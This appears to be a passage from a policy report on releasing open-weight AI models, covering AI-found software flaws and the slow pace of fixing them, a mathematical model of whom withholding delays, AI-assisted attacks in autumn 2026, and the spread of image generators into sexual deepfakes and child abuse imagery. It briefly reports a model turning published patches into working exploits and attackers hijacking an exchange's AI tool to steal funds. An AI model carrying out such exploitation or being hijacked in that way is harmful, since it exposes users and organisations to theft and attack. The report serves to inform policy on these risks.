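Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or power company can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and can adapt it to its own systems. Security researchers can examine an open model in ways that a closed model's owner does not permit. Any estimate of the net harm from publishing weights has to include these benefits.

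### The adaptation buffer

AI policy researchers sometimes call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Society can use this time to prepare for the capability instead of trying to keep it secret forever. For hacking, preparation means finding and fixing flaws, getting the fixes onto people's computers, and improving defences that do not depend on any particular flaw.

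Project Glasswing used the buffer mainly to find flaws. Epoch AI examined the records of 21 important organisations and found that serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Some of the increase must come from the extra money spent on searching, since earlier models could already find many flaws. This hardly matters to defenders, because a flaw is equally worth fixing whichever model found it.

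Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. If the 217 fixes took the seven months from April to November, the remaining 4,866 would take about 13 years at the same rate.

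The real situation is probably better than this. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the list, some reports were presumably recent, and the most dangerous flaws may have been fixed first. But the imbalance is so large that accounting for these possibilities is unlikely to remove it. AI made searching for flaws far faster, while maintainers, many of them volunteers, still had to check each report and make sure that a fix didn't break something else.

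A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers used to have some time to deliver a fix after publishing it because few people could quickly work out what it repaired, but cheap models take that time away.

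The delay of five to seven months therefore produced a long list of known flaws and a smaller number of repairs. It also gave security teams practice with AI tools. It was much too short to replace old hospital equipment or rewrite unsafe software, which takes years. A few more months would not have helped much with these problems unless maintainers had also received more money and staff for repairs.

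### Whom does withholding delay?

Restricting a model can delay defenders as well as attackers. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights or distil the model, while a small charity that maintains widely used software can do neither. Commey (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

The model has three groups. When a developer withholds an AI model, sophisticated attackers look for a substitute. Defenders also look for one, but may have fewer ways to get it. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easily available.

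For each group, the time until it obtains an adequate substitute is random, with a constant chance λ per year. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*).

Publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone at once. The expected gain for a group at time *t* is therefore this probability multiplied by how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's starting example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years.

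| Group | Chance of having no substitute after one year | Expected gain from open release, if usefulness is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers, with λ close to zero | Almost 100% | Almost 1.00 |

In this example, withholding the model delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers. But a release would most affect opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise get nothing.

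Whether release is a good idea depends on what each group does with the capability. Suppose one unit of it does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in the hands of sophisticated attackers. Defenders gain 0.50 from a release and sophisticated attackers gain 0.39, so release has an advantage of about 0.11. Withholding is better if the combined harm from opportunistic attackers and from being unable to recall the model exceeds 0.11 on the same scale. If sophisticated attackers need only four months on average to find a substitute, their gain from a release falls to 0.05 and the advantage rises to about 0.45.

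In a fuller version of Commey's model, controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with few restrictions are each best under some assumptions. How often each is best depends strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Commey does not conclude that developers should generally publish or withhold.

The model also gives a way to judge an arrangement like Project Glasswing. Early access gives selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before everyone else gets the model. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

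μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The next table uses Commey's λ of 0.95 for attackers. The deployment times are invented.

| Average time to deploy protection | Chance of success with a 7-month window | Chance with a 14-month window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 76% | 81% |
| 6 months | 56% | 66% |
| 12 months | 35% | 46% |

For defenders who need a year, doubling the window raises the chance from 35% to 46%, while halving the time they need raises it to 56%. Money spent on faster repairs can therefore achieve more than a longer restriction, particularly for organisations that are slow to update. Glasswing's partners included large technology companies that could probably act within weeks, but the maintainers of software with the 4,866 outstanding flaws would be much further down the table.

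The assumption of a constant chance per year fits poorly with Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro, which gave every group a substitute at about the same time, whether or not the group had been looking for one. The longer-run benefit of withholding a model therefore depends less on how well its owner guards it than on how soon another company publishes a similar one.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that the spread of these capabilities could severely affect economies, public safety and national security. Reports from three countries show that AI-assisted attacks increased that autumn.

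Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted hacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

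K3.1 Pro cannot have caused the rise in Japan, because Moonshot introduced it a week after those 16 days ended. GLM-5.3 became available at about the right time to have contributed, and attackers could also use GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. But the British report mentions resold access as well as open models, so some attackers may have used closed ones. The reports don't give the number of attacks involving each kind. More publicity might also have encouraged victims to report breaches, although that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise.

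The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is evidence that open-weight models did not immediately give criminals attacks that defenders couldn't stop. It also suggests that many attackers did not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview, so restricting that model could have done little to stop them. They resemble Commey's opportunistic attackers, who gain most when a capable model becomes cheap and easy to get.

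However, many organisations do not follow good practice. If attackers ignored a small clinic because breaking in took a day's work, they may attack it with the same technique once a model can do the work for a few dollars. Agencies can also describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and novel methods are more likely to go unnoticed.

The number of recorded software flaws has risen similarly. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400.

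Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month without obvious disaster. Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious flaws in late October, which some people called "Black October", but still expected a costly period of adjustment rather than a collapse of public infrastructure. Lambert pointed out that after finding an exploit, an attacker still has to get several more steps right.

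The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released to attackers and defenders alike in April. By September, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for five months and had fixed some of the flaws that attackers would have found with it. In April, both sides would have got the model on the same day, before any of those fixes. The damage might still have been modest.

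Large individual attacks are just as hard to interpret. In late October, hackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after hijacking one of its AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to new risks because the industry had already suffered many large thefts.

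Cheaper AI, including open-weight models, very probably contributed to a large rise in ordinary attacks. There is much less evidence so far of attacks that required a Mythos-level model. K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only about a month when the FBI issued its warning, and criminals may need longer than that to build reliable tools around a new model.

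## Image generators: spread after released weights were known to cause harm

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public too briefly to show what happens to a dangerous open-weight model in the long run. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, has been public since 22 August 2022. People soon adapted it to make deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people), including sexual images of adults who never consented. People have also used image generators to make images of child sexual abuse.

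Version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion has the worst record. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

### When did people recognise the harm?

Nobody had set a capability threshold for image generators in 2022, so the date when their harm was recognised is a matter of judgement. The most defensible choice is October 2023, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, published its first research on AI-generated material. Its analysts had first seen such images that spring, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), but the October report presented the evidence to governments and developers.

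Sexual deepfakes of adults predate Stable Diffusion, so they don't provide a clear starting date. The starting date could also be December 2023, when Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Outside experts confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned* (2024). Choosing December would shorten each later delay by two months.

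| Date | Event | Months after October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion comes out | −14 |
| November 2022 | Stability AI releases version 2.0, trained on filtered data | −11 |
| October 2023 | IWF publishes its first report on AI-generated abuse images | 0 |
| August 2024 | Runway removes version 1.5 from Hugging Face | 10 |
| July 2026 | The EU's ban on nudification apps becomes law | 33 |
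| December 2026 | The ban starts to apply | 38 |

### Filtering the next version and removing the old one

Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, because a model trained on few such images is worse at making them. The filter could affect only people who upgraded, and those who wanted explicit images had the most reason not to. Many users disliked the new version and stayed with 1.5. More than two years later, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were 1.5 and the later XL. Version 1.5 alone had more than three million downloads a month.

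Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, not a response to abuse. Around the same time, LAION published a cleaned version of its data. This helps developers of new models but doesn't change models already trained on the old data, so the Stanford researcher David Thiel wanted those withdrawn too.

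A community account had put another copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face by 7 September. The copy's page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.98 million monthly downloads in January 2025, but Hugging Face's later counts from April and November show that these numbers are erratic.

| Count taken in 2025 | Version 1.5, monthly downloads | Companion model for editing images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2.98 million | 0.56 million |
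| April | 3.77 million | 3.31 million |
| November | 2.36 million | 0.48 million |

The number of people using the companion model is unlikely to have risen sixfold in three months and then fallen by even more. Software can download a model automatically each time it starts on a new machine, so a few large services may account for much of the change. The 37% fall in downloads of 1.5 between April and November is therefore weak evidence that people were giving it up. All three counts come from after Runway removed the model, so they can't show whether the removal reduced use at first, but they do show that use continued.

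### Growth in deepfake models

Hawkins and colleagues measured the spread of deepfake tools. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022, for every model whose maker had tagged it "Celebrity". Most are small add-on files that adapt a general model to depict one person. By the end of December 2024, there were 34,439 models with this tag, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times.

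Makers uploaded an average of about 1,325 of these models a month over 26 months. In December 2024, 14 months after IWF's first report, they uploaded almost 2,400. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the search could find only models that were still online, and older ones had had more time to disappear.

It is uncertain how many of the models were used for sexual images. Makers had tagged 14.5% "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. In a smaller sample they labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 deepfake models depicted women. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

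A new open-weight model can quickly add to the problem. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image generator, in August 2024, the month Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the same sample, deepfake versions of Flux had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai by December, nearly as many as the 759,000 that deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion had collected since the site opened. The sample includes only models with the base model's name in their title, so it probably misses many older Stable Diffusion versions. Even so, if Runway had recalled every copy of 1.5 that August, people could have switched to Flux. This is one reason the spread did not level off as an epidemic does.

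Download counts are a better measure of use than the number of models, but still a rough one. Someone can download a model and never run it, or make thousands of images with a single copy.

### What the counts of abuse images show

IWF counts the images and videos it has found and confirmed as showing child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 AI-generated images for 2025, about 1% of the abuse images IWF recorded that year. IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024.

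IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the combined total for 2025 at 14% above the previous year. This implies about 7,000 still images in 2024, so still images fell by roughly 35% while the total rose.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about 7,000 (calculated from the 14% rise) | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
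| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

The 2026 figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) confirms that it covers only still images. There were more of these images in half a year than in all of 2025, but slightly fewer than in 2024.

The trend also depends on whether reports or images are counted. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193. The number of still images fell by a third that year. One report can lead to a single image or to thousands, so a few large collections can change the image count considerably.

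IWF's counts can rise even when the amount of material doesn't, because more searching finds more images. According to CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025*, the counts combine reports from the public, companies and police with the charity's own searches. The AI count can also be too low. IWF's analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the real victim it depicts. As generators improve, analysts may mistake more AI images for photographs and leave them out of the AI count.

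Reports from children avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how hard IWF searches. Under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving images the child believed someone had faked, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). IWF confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports involved illegal images, compared with 221 in all of 2025. These figures suggest a real increase, though children could only start marking images as faked in 2025, and use of the whole service was already growing quickly.

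The rise in videos is the hardest to explain by better detection. At the 2024 rate, searching ten times as hard in 2025 would have turned up about 130 videos, but IWF counted 3,443. AI video had become much better and easier to make. However, the rise in videos is little evidence about Stable Diffusion, which was designed for still images. Because an abuse image seldom shows which model made it, the counts measure harm from a whole series of image and video generators, not from the weights published in 2022 alone.

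### Rules on hosting sites

Civitai provides the best evidence that a measure can work while the weights stay available. It prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors and enforced the rule, blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors, but more than 34,000 for depicting celebrities.

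Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real adults but not the models that could make them. A maker could upload a model with harmless sample pictures, and customers could then use it to make sexual images at home.

Enforcement may not fully explain the contrast. Child abuse material is illegal in many countries, which deters people from uploading it to a public site whatever the site's rules. Some makers also moved elsewhere. IWF found subscription services that offered models of children, some of them clearly based on known victims. Civitai's enforcement probably made these tools harder for casual users to find, but that doesn't show how many determined users gave up.

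Hugging Face's written rule was stricter and prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicts. In the Oxford sample, deepfake models made up 3.8% of image models on Hugging Face and 18.5% on Civitai. Within Hugging Face, the share was 0.3% among Stable Diffusion models and 14.5% among Flux models. The same rule applied to both, so the site's low overall share must have other causes too, such as what its users wanted. Hugging Face also seemed to act mainly after complaints, and nearly 200 deepfake models were still online in December 2024.

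### Payments and other services

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies, a much broader restriction than its earlier rule. The Oxford count ended five months before the ban, so it can't show how far downloads fell afterward.

Payment companies had power over Civitai because the site needed to sell its services, but they had far less over the people who made the models. The celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, so most makers were not doing it for the tips.

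Nudification sites are more commercial. A visitor uploads a photo of a clothed person and receives a fake nude image, without installing anything. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimates that these sites earn up to $36 million a year. A site that can't accept cards might find another way to get paid, but would probably lose customers who don't want the extra trouble.

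These sites also need hosting, advertising and email. A study of 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 found 88 sites with AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and 38 that hosted little else. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that the same mainstream companies supplied many of the 38. A few suppliers could therefore disrupt many sites, although owners may be able to reopen at a new address with another supplier.

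App stores have similar power over apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

### The EU ban

The EU's ban took effect 38 months after the IWF's first report, and most of that time passed before anyone had drafted the law. The European Commission proposed the package that came to include the ban in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). Companies had four more months before the ban applied.

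The EU's ban on nudification apps covers AI systems that companies put on the EU market to create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) says the ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such content. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions abuse detection as one such measure. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

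Nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December, the day the EU's ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites, and none rejected it because of its content. They avoided using photos of real people, so the test doesn't show how the sites would treat such photos. Many of the sites' visible safeguards consisted of asking users to confirm that they had consent.

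NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools. One day is far too little time to judge the ban, since regulators must investigate before they can fine anyone, but offshore owners evidently did not comply immediately.

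The ban could still reduce use substantially without removing any weights. At least two of the sites said they used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody can take back all the copies of Qwen, but a regulator can order a website to close or a search engine to stop listing it. Many visitors probably use these sites because they are convenient, and would not install a model themselves.

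For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, search results still led to domains that had already gone offline. The researchers want search engines to remove such results automatically and the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also note that the United States and Britain require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

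In February 2025 the British government also introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child abuse material. Police can't find every copy, but anyone who keeps one risks prosecution, even if they never visit a hosting site.

### Why larger models may spread differently

Stable Diffusion and Flux spread easily partly because people can run and even adapt them on a good home computer. Guides cited in the Oxford study call for 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Kimi K3's compressed weights need about 1.4 terabytes, 58 times as much. Someone who loses access to a hosted version of Kimi can't simply move it to a home computer, so controls on hosting companies should work better for the largest models than they have for image generators. This advantage may not last, because developers may eventually fit today's dangerous abilities into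 much smaller models.

Each sexual deepfake harms a particular person, so preventing 90% of them does a great deal of good even if the other 10% continue. The same success rate would be much less reassuring for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one person who still misused it could cause a catastrophe. Deepfakes also tend to appear online, where researchers and victims can find them, whereas someone planning an attack with a private copy of a model has a strong reason to leave no public trace.
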